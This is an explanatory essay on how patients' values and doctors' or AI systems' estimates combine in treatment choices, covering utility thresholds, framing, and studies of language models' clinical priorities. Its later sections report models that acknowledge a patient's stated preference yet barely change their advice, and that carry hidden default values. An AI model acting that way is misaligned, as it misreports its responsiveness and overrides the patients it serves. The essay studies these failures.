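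These patients may have understood the odds correctly. To someone who wants the next year to settle the family's affairs, a 10% risk of dying this week may well outweigh a better chance of being alive in five years. Others with the same disease feel differently. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a review of research on newer lung cancer drugs, describes patients who would take a risk for a small chance of lasting survival.

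The probabilities have changed too. In *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians*, a study of patients aged 90 or over with early lung cancer, 87% were alive a year after surgery and 83% a year after radiation. Surgeons probably operated on the fitter patients, which would make surgery look better than it is. Still, even at that age, the early disadvantage of surgery that mattered so much in 1978 was no longer visible after a year.

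In the second study, *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 business executives) about treatments for laryngeal cancer. About 60% of patients survived three years after surgery, compared with 30% to 40% after radiation. About 20% of the volunteers would have chosen radiation to keep their voices. By the simple calculation above, these would be the people who valued life without natural speech below a threshold between 0.5 and 0.67.

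Twenty per cent of 37 is about seven people, so the exact share is uncertain. In *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982) raised the more serious problem that none of the volunteers had cancer. People with cancer are often anxious or depressed, which affects how they decide. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, Otto and colleagues (1997) questioned 46 patients who had lost the larynx. Again, 20% would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. That makes the 1981 result more credible, although these patients had already adapted to the loss and were no longer facing the choice.

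The medical facts behind the 1981 study are also out of date. In a trial of three treatments meant to save the larynx, 76% of patients were alive after two years whichever treatment they had (Newswise, 2001). If such a treatment gave the same chance of survival as surgery, the threshold in the example would rise to 1, and anyone who minded losing their voice at all would do better to avoid surgery.

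### Why the expert should not supply both numbers

A doctor who knows p but guesses u to save time may guess wrong. Otto and colleagues also asked 13 health professionals what their patients would want, and 46% believed that patients would accept a shorter life to keep the larynx, more than twice the share of patients who said they would.

Professionals can also consider an outcome less bad than patients do. Cancer Research UK's *A study looking at how people with cancer of the larynx make decisions about treatment* describes time trade-off interviews with 49 people who had been through treatment for head and neck cancer and 73 professionals. The patients gave every outcome a lower utility than the professionals did. The largest gap was for chemotherapy and radiation with more side effects, which the patients rated at 0.36 and the professionals at 0.49.

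Sometimes neither group clearly cares more about avoiding an outcome, because more people in one group would take a risk but those in the other would take a larger one. *Risk taking propensity* compared how far surgeons, nurses and patients would go to avoid a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. It found that 45% of the 20 surgeons would gamble with their lives to avoid one, compared with 38% of the 100 patients and 13% of the 30 nurses. But the surgeons who would gamble would risk only about 5% of their remaining life expectancy, while the patients would risk about 32%.

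An AI adviser can also either ask the patient for u or supply it. Bundorf and Polyakova warn that expert advice from a machine "imposes expert preferences on individual choices". If the adviser could estimate u more accurately than a surgeon, the error would be smaller, but greater accuracy would not give it the authority to override the patient's own answer.

### What the calculation takes for granted

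Anyone who uses the formula assumes, first, that p and u can be estimated separately. The doctor should be able to estimate the chance of survival without judging how much a voice matters, and the patient should be able to value the voice without being swayed by how the doctor presents the odds. In practice, the two estimates are not always separate. O'Brien cites an experiment in which doctors liked a treatment better when told that 90% of patients survived it than when told that 10% died.

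The list of outcomes must also be complete. The larynx example assumed that everyone who survived radiation had full health, which is too generous. Hamilton, Bins and colleagues (2016), in *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, used the time trade-off method to ask 114 people how they valued life after treatment. On average, they gave a good result 0.56 after removal of the larynx and 0.64 after chemotherapy with radiation. They valued a poor result about the same after either treatment, at 0.33 and 0.32.

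With these averages for good results and the invented survival figures, surgery scores 0.60 × 0.56, or about 0.34, and radiation scores 0.40 × 0.64, or about 0.26. Surgery scores clearly higher even though its utility of 0.56 is well below the threshold of 0.67, because that threshold applies only if radiation would restore the patient to full health. If life after radiation has a utility of 0.64, surgery needs a utility of only about 0.43 to match it. An adviser who forgot to mention the side effects of radiation could do the arithmetic correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

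Finally, the patient must have a reasonably stable u. In the Cancer Research UK study, 18 of the 49 patients changed their preferred treatment during the interview. They may have learned something about what they valued, or their answers may never have been settled.

### Objections to a single number

The standard gamble and the time trade-off often give different utilities for the same state, and the difference can be large enough to change the treatment. Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues (1994), in *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients*, put both kinds of question to 30 Dutch men who had recovered from testicular cancer. One imaginary future, a two-year life that included six months of chemotherapy, scored 0.64 on average by the time trade-off and 0.81 by the standard gamble. In the larynx example, where the threshold is 0.67, a patient with a score of 0.64 would have radiation and a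 patient with a score of 0.81 would have surgery.

The usual reply is that the time trade-off needs a correction. Dividing 12 years by 15 treats every year as equally valuable, but most people care more about the next few years than about distant ones. Giving up years at the end of life therefore costs them less than it seems, and the simple score makes the illness look worse than they really find it. Stiggelbout and colleagues measured this with gambles on length of life, like those in the 1978 study, and summed up each man's attitude in a number, r. They then corrected his score by raising it to the power r:

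corrected utility = (years in full health ÷ years in ill health)^r

If r is 1, every year counts equally and the score does not change, but if r is below 1, the man is risk-averse and the score rises. The average r was 0.74, and 85% of the men were risk-averse. After the correction, the two methods no longer differed significantly for three of the four futures. For the two-year life with chemotherapy, the average score rose only to 0.71, still well below 0.81. The correction also requires more questions, which four of the men could not answer, mostly because they found them too hypothetical.

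A deeper objection is that some people have values they won't trade. In *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, Bursztajn and Hamm (1982) responded to the lung cancer study by pointing out that some people live by rules, and that a rule against suicide might stop a patient from considering a gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death. In the standard gamble, such a patient might refuse any risk of death. The calculation would then give life without speech a utility of 1, as if losing the voice did not matter, even though the patient might mind the loss terribly. The time trade-off involves no gamble and might suit this patient better, but it also fails when patients refuse other kinds of trade. In the Cancer Research UK study, 31% of the patients would not switch from their preferred treatment even to live longer, compared with 5% of the professionals.

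Bursztajn and Hamm also worried about what frightened patients leave out. A patient newly diagnosed with a severe illness may forget how the choice will affect a partner or children, and may seem more self-interested or more cautious than ever before. Some people think it good to die quickly and with dignity, as a patient may under anaesthetic, but they cannot say so in answer to a question about years of life. Bursztajn and Hamm suggested that doctors keep using the methods, but use several of them within a supportive conversation and compare the results with their own impression of what the patient wants.

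Shahar (2021), in *The Ethical Implications of Shared Medical Decision Making without Providing Adequate Computational Support*, argues that doing without the calculation is worse. Neither patients nor doctors are good at combining many probabilities and preferences in their heads, so he proposes that the patient supply the preferences, the doctor supply the medical knowledge, and a computer do the arithmetic. He calls an authentic choice practically impossible without such help. That seems too strong for the larynx example, where a patient can compare two survival rates and consider how much their voice matters to them without a computer. His claim is more plausible for decisions with several stages, such as the gangrene case, where few people could work out unaided that waiting scores slightly higher.

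Shahar's better argument is that the doctor can change the numbers and see whether the advice changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. This answers much of the worry about imprecise utilities, because the patient only needs to know which side of the threshold they are on. If survival after surgery is 60%, a patient whose utility is measured at 0.8 should have surgery even if the true figure is 0.7. If survival is 55%, the same error would change the decision, and the doctor should ask again in a different way before booking the operation. Sensitivity analysis helps less with a patient who refuses to gamble with life at all, because their reason is not a matter of degree, and the doctor would have to ask what it is.

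## Whether an expert's facts are free of values

The larynx calculation took the surgeon's survival figures as given, and the patient's only input was how much a voice was worth. Brock doubted that doctors could keep their own values out of such figures. Before a patient hears any numbers, someone has chosen which treatments to compare, which results to count, how much evidence to require and how to word the odds, and two honest doctors with the same training may make these choices differently.

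### Which options the patient hears about

Patients can choose only among the treatments they know about, and in Britain doctors largely decide which ones to mention. The leading authority on this is the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023). The case concerned a 39-year-old man who went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains and vomiting. A consultant cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, thought his illness did not fit a standard diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. When she saw him during a second admission, he looked much better and said he had no pain. She saw no reason to give him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, and did not mention the option to him. He went home three days later and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that he would have taken the drug if he had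 been told about it, and would have lived.

Some doctors would have prescribed the drug, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported Labinjoh, and the court held that this was enough. The justices gave the hypothetical example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and, with the support of responsible colleagues, judges only four to be reasonable. The doctor must describe the advantages and risks of all four but need not mention the other six. In the full judgment, published by the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting as *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024), the justices add that the doctor may not narrow the four to the one he or she prefers.

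The family's barrister, Robert Weir, argued that this "hollows out" the right to choose that Nadine Montgomery had won. The justices replied that *Montgomery* had always left the choice of suitable treatments to professional skill. They also worried that doctors would otherwise have to describe treatments they thought wrong for the patient, overwhelm patients with information, and guess what a court might later call reasonable. They quoted an earlier judge's example of a common treatment that is dangerous for one patient because of other drugs he or she already takes. Few patients would resent a doctor for not mentioning that treatment.

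In *The Supreme Court on consent for treatment* (2023), Abeezar Sarela, a surgeon in Leeds, gave a harder example. Some surgeons prefer to do an operation through a large incision and others prefer keyhole surgery, and both groups have sound reasons. A patient whose surgeon offers only the large incision has no grounds for complaint, even though the patient might have preferred keyhole surgery. Sarela thought it would be fairer to require doctors to mention any treatment that every group in the specialty would accept, though he admitted this would be difficult in practice. The family in *McCulloch* might have lost even under that rule, since one responsible group of doctors would not have given the drug.

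A doctor may call a treatment unreasonable because it wouldn't help or because a small chance of benefit isn't worth the side effects. The first judgment is mostly medical, as with whether an anti-inflammatory helps a patient who has no pain, but the second is partly about the patient. The patient never hears of the treatment, so they cannot tell which judgment the doctor made.

### Which outcomes the expert counts

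In the 1978 lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues, survival looked better with surgery at five years and with radiation at one year, so two doctors could both give true figures and still steer a patient towards different treatments. Reporting survival at several points would solve that problem, but a doctor still can't report everything that might matter to a patient, from hair loss to weeks away from work. The doctor has to guess what this patient would want to know, and can guess better by first asking about the patient's life.

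### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have an argument that values enter even when the expert does nothing but judge whether a claim is true. Richard Rudner gave it its best-known form in 1953. It is called the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong when drawing a conclusion from evidence. Applied to medicine, it has five premises:

1. Experts often have to accept or reject a claim, such as that a shadow on a scan is cancer.
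2. Evidence never makes such a claim certain, so the expert may accept a false claim or reject a true one.
3. These two mistakes have different consequences.
4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.

An expert who accepts or rejects claims therefore has to make value judgements, even on the factual side of the division of labour.

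Some arithmetic makes the fourth premise clearer. Let p be the probability that the shadow is cancer, M the harm of missing a cancer and F the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Ignoring the shadow has an expected harm of p × M, and doing the biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. The biopsy is the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two radiologists may agree that a shadow has a 5% chance of being cancer, yet one tells the patient that the scan is clear and the other calls it suspicious, because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. The patient thinks they disagree about the medical facts. Something similar may have happened in *McCulloch*, where one of Labinjoh's reasons was that there was "no clear diagnosis" of pericarditis.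 How clear a diagnosis has to be before a doctor treats it depends on the harm of leaving it untreated and the harm of the drug.

Richard Jeffrey disputed the first premise in 1956. He argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to live with the consequences. The radiologist would tell the patient "5%", and the patient would decide how to weigh a missed cancer against a biopsy. Eddy wanted this strict division of labour for Mrs Smith.

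Rudner had anticipated the reply, and answered that an expert who reports 5% has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, which may also be wrong. This is true, but it is a weak objection because the expert can give a range. Heather Douglas raised a stronger one in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours before anyone could calculate a rate, and they disagreed. A survival figure given to a patient may depend on many such decisions, which the doctor did not make and could not list. Eddy's use of the highest of four trial results is a rare case where a reader can see the decision.

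Under this argument, facts still don't depend on the expert's values. If 30 of 100 such shadows turn out to be cancer, both radiologists were wrong to say 5%. But the argument does give doctors a reason to tell patients the probability instead of a verdict whenever patients might reasonably disagree about which mistake is worse.

### How the expert words the odds

Even a bare probability has to be put into words. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and three colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients lived, and others read how many died.

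| Out of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Radiation: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

The two versions contain the same information. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. They explain that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students who knew statistics than among patients.

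Even a doctor who states only facts can influence a patient's choice, because "90 live" and "10 die" are equally factual but lead about a quarter of people to choose different treatments. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would choose consistently if they translated every description into one standard form, but people do not do this unprompted. A hospital could make its patients' choices consistent by imposing a standard form, but it would then have picked the wording that favours one of the treatments. It seems better to give patients both versions and ask whether their choice stays the same. A patient who switches has learned that their preference is weaker than they thought.

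AI systems can be sensitive to wording too. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) gave clinical cases to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, language models now long out of date, and had them answer as doctors. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the figures described survival and 12% of the time when they described deaths. That gap of 63 percentage points is more than twice the 26-point gap among people in the 1982 study. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that being good at arithmetic is not enough to prevent the effect.

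### Watson's ranking

In *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) reject one way of protecting the division of labour, which is to treat an AI system's output as ordinary medical evidence, like a blood test, and leave the values to the doctor and patient. They argue that a doctor who recommends a treatment has to understand its benefits and harms and explain them to the patient, and cannot do so if nobody can follow how the system reached its result. They also think doctors cannot fix problems that arose while designers were building the system. They prefer designers and doctors to work together from the start.

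The view that an expert's facts are free of values is more plausible for a system that estimates the chance of cancer than for one that ranks treatments, because a ranking already combines probabilities with values. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) describes how the system combined details from the patient's medical record with published research and its training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Watson then sorted treatments into green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival.

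Watson gives the same green list to a patient who would give up some months of life to avoid vomiting through the rest and to a patient who wants every available month. The values in such a ranking may be called default values, meaning the trade-offs an adviser's recommendations express when the person advised has stated no preferences. McDougall objected that Watson's default values were the same for everyone and hidden. Nothing prompted the doctor or patient to notice that the ranking contained a value judgement, so they might take it for the correct answer. She warned that "doctor knows best" could return as "computer knows best".

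McDougall thought Watson left patients with too small a part, even if it only advised doctors. Doctors could see information on side effects, discuss the list with the patient and choose from the amber section, but the patient's values would come in only as a reaction to a list that someone else had ordered. She wanted "value-flexible" AI, which would ask for the patient's goals first and rank treatments according to them. She thought AI used in this way could help doctors, who now rarely ask about goals.

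Her objection to covert values is stronger than her objection to the order of events. A doctor who says "this list puts living longest first, so tell me if something else matters more" gives the patient a real chance to reorder it. Still, people tend to give extra weight to the first item on a list, and a busy doctor may not say this.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021) tried to make the dispute more precise in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. They used the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns how well a person makes a decision, and practical autonomy, which concerns whether the person can act on it. How Watson presents its results may affect decisional autonomy, for example if a green label with no stated reason persuades a patient. How Watson produces its knowledge may affect practical autonomy, for example if its list omits the treatment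 that would suit the patient.

They also proposed a test borrowed from research on decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients choose. Researchers can measure value-congruence, or how well the treatment a patient ends up with matches what that patient said mattered. If patients whose doctors used Watson had worse matches than other patients, that would be evidence for McDougall's worry. But the test depends on patients being able to say what matters to them, and it would not detect an adviser that had changed their values before the researchers asked.

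### Reasons a patient can use

A related argument starts from the idea that a doctor owes the patient a justification. A treatment is justified to a patient only if it fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. When a system gives only a recommendation, the patient cannot see whether the treatment fits, even if it does. The patient with laryngeal cancer who hears only that surgery is best for people like her may be getting excellent advice, but she cannot check it against her values.

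Explaining how the algorithm works would not help the patient much. She might learn that the stage of her tumour counted for more than her age, but not whether the system gave any weight to her voice. It would be more useful to tell her that surgery came first because it offered the longest life, and that radiation would come first if she valued speech above a certain level. Defenders of this argument therefore want designers to build the values into the system as explicit quantities that the doctor and patient can see and dispute. This demand is reasonable for a preference-sensitive decision that the patient has time to think about. It can be too strict in an emergency, and some patients would rather trust a good doctor than inspect the reasons.

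### What language models prioritise

Unlike Watson, a language model has no stated ranking rule, so researchers have to infer its values from its recommendations. To do this, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built VALUEPRISM, a test made up of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically defensible recommendations. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Language models drafted the cases and physicians reviewed them, rejecting 60 of 110. The researchers gave the dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States, who answered each once, and to 12 language models, which answered each ten times.

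For every option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) each of four values common in medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing what is best for the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Subtracting the scores of option 2 from those of option 1 gives a difference, Δ, for each value. They then looked for the weights, w, that best explained a decision-maker's choices:

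log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

The log-odds is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of times the decision-maker chose option 1. Suppose option 1 promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while option 2 promotes autonomy and does not affect beneficence. Then Δ_B is 1 and Δ_A is −2. A model with weights of 0.6 for beneficence and 0.5 for autonomy has log-odds of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so it should choose option 1 about 40% of the time.

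Finally, the researchers turned the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a value = exp(w ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(w ÷ T) over all four values

They set T at 0.262, the figure that best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. With T that small, a weight only 0.1 higher gives a share almost one and a half times as large. The shares are good for comparing decision-makers, but they don't measure the rate at which a model would trade one value for another.

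The models rarely changed their answers when given the same case again. Chandak and colleagues measured variation with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 among the physicians, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

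The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since 25 physicians will disagree more than one model asked repeatedly. A single physician might also give the same answer ten times. But patients who see different physicians benefit from their disagreement. If patients all consult one model, they don't get that benefit, and any unusual priorities in its advice would affect all of them.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range that covers 95% of individual physicians, measured by distance from the physicians' pooled profile. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians. Falling within the physicians' range is a fairly easy test, because each physician answered each case only once, which makes individual profiles noisy and the range wide. The four outliers are more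 informative because they fell outside even this wide range.

The results also depend partly on how the researchers scored the options. When eight physicians scored them again, pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time. Ranking the models by how much they differed from the physicians gave nearly the same order as before, but the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The finding that a model gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did is therefore safer than the finding that it ranked justice third.

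A patient could not easily have detected this from the models' explanations. On average, a response mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally, before choosing one side. Chandak and colleagues consider letting patients consult several models with different priorities, as they might seek a second opinion. The 12 models differed about as much as the physicians did. But choosing the models and deciding how to count their votes would also require value judgements.

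### Whether stated values change the advice

Default values would matter less if a model dropped them as soon as a patient expressed a preference. The physician Sanjay Basu tested this in a pilot study, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026). He gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, first with no stated preference and then with one of 12 statements added, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

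Basu's sensitivity index is the size of the change divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. A model that moved from 3 to 2 would score 0.25. The averages ran from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or roughly half a point to one point on the scale. Yet in every trial with a stated preference, the output of all four models included a statement that the preference had been acknowledged. Eight of the preferences implied a direction of change. DeepSeek-R1 always moved in that direction, while Gemini 3 Pro did so for five of the eight.

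The gap between acknowledging a patient's values and acting on them is worrying, but the study probably exaggerates it. The averages include four statements that Basu did not expect to change how aggressive the treatment was, such as a wish to hear all the options. The statements about risk and quality of life moved the models further, by about 0.3 on the index. A model that starts at 2 can also fall only to 1, so its highest possible score for a patient who wants gentler care is 0.25. And someone with chest pain may need much the same tests whatever they value. The perfect rate of acknowledgement also means little, because the models reported it by filling in a true-or-false field.

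The study cannot establish how well models respond to patients, because it used only two cases, ran each once and had no doctor check the ratings. VALUEPRISM gives some independent support. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden details of their cases, three models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they were given the same case twice. The models detected the change in values but usually gave the same advice. Developers have since released successors to the models in both studies, so the scores are of historical interest, but researchers can reuse the methods.

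Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Asking it to score each treatment against several criteria raised the index from 0.167 to 0.229, and so did asking it to state its own default values first. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering lowered the index slightly. None of the changes was statistically significant.

### Labels for a model's values

The RAISE Symposium, a group concerned with responsible AI in healthcare, has proposed that medical AI systems carry "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. As Basu describes them, the labels would disclose a system's default values about the care of individuals, such as how it weighs length of life against quality, and about the allocation of resources, including any influence from its operator's business model.

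Labels would address McDougall's complaint that values in AI are covert, and they might embarrass a company whose system quietly favoured expensive treatments. But they would be hard to write. GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case, so one label per model might mislead, and every new version would need retesting. A label that ranked four values would also imply more precision than VALUEPRISM could provide. It would be more useful to report how far the system's advice departs from that of a panel of physicians, and how much that advice changes when a patient states a preference.

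A doctor who reads that an AI system leans towards aggressive heart treatment can allow for that when advising a patient who dreads hospitals. A patient consulting the system alone would have to guess how much to discount its advice. That patient would get more help from a system that first asked how they felt about hospitals, then showed which treatment it would recommend if length of life mattered less.

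## Whether patients know their own values

A system that asks patients how they feel about hospitals can help only if they can answer. Eddy assumed that Mrs Smith could weigh 15 deaths against 1,000 false alarms once she had the figures. But patients can fail to contribute their values to a decision in four ways. They may not have formed a preference, may have one but be unable to state it, may wrongly predict how they will feel, or may change their mind later. Any of these can lead to regret, but they call for different kinds of help.

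### Preferences that do not exist yet

Someone who has never thought about dialysis may have no preference about it. If a doctor asks whether they would want it, they will probably still answer, based on whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which gamble they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Many chose the safer gamble but asked a higher price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen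 the safer gamble.

A student with a settled ranking of the two gambles would have ranked them the same way both times. The usual explanation is that choosing makes people think about the chance of winning, while naming a price makes them start from the size of the prize. Something similar may have happened to the men in the study by Stiggelbout and colleagues, who valued the same two-year life at 0.64 by one method and 0.81 by another.

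The students had no reason to care about these gambles before the experiment, whereas most patients have some idea of what their voice or their independence means to them. Many patients still have not formed a view of particular treatments. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reviews research on older people with several chronic illnesses. In four studies, between 12% and 42% of patients did not prefer any specific life-sustaining treatment or had not established a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them. Some of these patients may have wanted none of the treatments, so the share with no preference is probably lower.

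Surveys can hide the problem, because they record the same answer whether someone formed a preference years ago or on reading the question. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, another review, reports that in three of the four studies of people's general goals for care, participants rated preferences that researchers had written in advance.

### Preferences without words

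A patient may also care about something and be unable to say what it is. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) describes a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Before removing the cancer and rebuilding the area, surgeons explained in depth how the operation would affect eating, drinking and speech, and the patient was satisfied. For the first week after surgery, the patient breathed and ate through tubes and communicated on a whiteboard. A month later, the patient could eat soft food and be understood, but then improvement slowed. At six months, the patient felt disappointed and resentful. The patient agreed that the surgeons had explained what to expect, but was unhappy in a way that was hard to put into words.

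Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon based the case on real examples from plastic surgery departments and changed details to protect patients. The case illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. It is also unclear whether the patient had cared all along about something the consent discussion missed, or came to care about it only after losing it.

*Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* reports the same uncertainty in interviews about using brain stimulation to improve thinking. Participants could usually give opinions on the ethics of enhancement in general, but found it harder to say how they personally would experience it. The researchers first suspected a fault in their interviews, and later considered whether people can imagine such an experience at all. Better questions would help only if the participants already had views they could not express.

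### Predicting one's own feelings

A patient can state a firm preference clearly and still base it on a mistake about how they will feel. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the early research, found that people often misjudge how strong these feelings will be or how long they will last, an error they called impact bias. The Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of their work gives two of the causes: focalism, or thinking about one aspect of the future and disregarding the rest, and immune neglect, or overlooking one's own ability to explain away and recover from bad experiences.

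In 2008 the physicians Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold applied these ideas to serious illness. A patient told their kidneys are failing may picture the hours attached to a dialysis machine and forget the rest of the week, an error called focalism. Halpern and Arnold added that patients often fail to foresee changes in what they value. A keen hillwalker who loses the use of their legs may come to care more about music or friends, and so mind the loss less than they expected.

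Halpern and Arnold had to rely on research from outside medicine, and direct evidence from patients is still scarce. Van den Bosch, Roos and colleagues (2021), in *Are patients accurate forecasters of their emotional response to medical conditions?*, searched 5,726 articles and found seven that met their criteria. Only three followed the same people over time, and none concerned diseases that gradually destroy the nervous system, where patients often have to plan ahead.

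One of the three followed 33 people who were waiting for a kidney transplant. Their quality of life improved, but a year after the operation it was 8.5 points lower than they had predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Another followed women who were about to have a breast removed. The 54 who had no reconstruction expected their quality of life to fall by 8.6 points, but it fell by less than 3. The 42 who had immediate reconstruction were less satisfied with their breasts, and felt less attractive, than they had expected. A woman who made both errors would overestimate how much reconstruction would improve her life.

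These studies are small, but people erred in the direction Wilson and Gilbert would expect, exaggerating both the gain from a good outcome and the harm from a bad one. The errors are also modest. A mistake of 6 or 8 points in 100 would matter mainly to patients who only slightly preferred one treatment.

### How patients and the public rate disability

Larger errors appear when researchers compare people who have a condition with people imagining it. *Decision-making strategies*, an article on how patients choose, gives two early examples on the utility scale. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56, while people without kidney failure guessed 0.39. People with a colostomy (a stoma of the large bowel) rated it at 0.92, while patients without one rated it at 0.80.

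Patients may say they are happier than they are, or may compare themselves only with other sick people. In *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, the physician Peter Ubel and his colleagues concluded that patients do misreport their well-being, but that healthy people also mispredict how illness would affect them.

One study that van den Bosch and colleagues reviewed reduced misreporting by asking people about their mood on handheld devices as they went about their lives. It compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people, rating mood on a scale from −2 to +2. The healthy people predicted that their mood on dialysis would be about one point lower than the patients' actual mood. The patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they were healthy, but by less, predicting a mood 0.33 points higher than the healthy people's actual mood.

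Having lived with a condition does not always correct the error. Another study used the time trade-off with 195 people who currently or formerly had a colostomy or similar opening, asking how much life they would give up to live without one. Current patients would give up 19 months on average. The 100 former patients, whose operations surgeons had reversed, would give up 43 months, almost the same as the 44 months for 567 members of the public. The scale ran to 119 months, so the utility of life with a colostomy was about 0.84 for current patients and 0.64 for former ones. A difference of that size would change the treatment in the larynx example, where the threshold was 0.67.

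The former patients knew what a colostomy was like, yet they rated it about the same as people who had never had one. They may have forgotten how well they coped. Current patients may also have had a reason to think well of a condition they could not escape. An adviser therefore can't assume that the rating should always come from people with experience. Patients also sometimes give the lower ratings. The head and neck cancer patients interviewed for Cancer Research UK's study rated every outcome lower than professionals did.

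Still, advisers can reduce one source of error without taking over the decision. When Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein asked people to think about how they might adapt to a chronic illness or disability, the gap between these people's ratings and patients' ratings shrank.

### Changing one's mind

Even a well-founded preference may be out of date by the time a doctor acts on it. This matters most near the end of life, when doctors may have to rely on wishes the patient recorded earlier. Two systematic reviews seem to disagree about how often those wishes change.

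Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 59 relevant articles, 24 of which had usable figures. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences were generally more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without serious illness. Decisions to refuse a treatment were more stable than decisions to have it.

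*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the 15 better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed theirs.

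The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they often count different things. A patient who states ten preferences and changes one of them has kept 90% of their preferences, but Murali and colleagues would count that patient as unstable. More interviews also give people more chances to change. If each patient had a 10% chance of changing at each new interview, independently of earlier interviews, 10% would have changed by the second interview and 47% by the seventh. The later review therefore shows that researchers who ask only twice can miss many changes, but not that most seriously ill patients lack lasting wishes.

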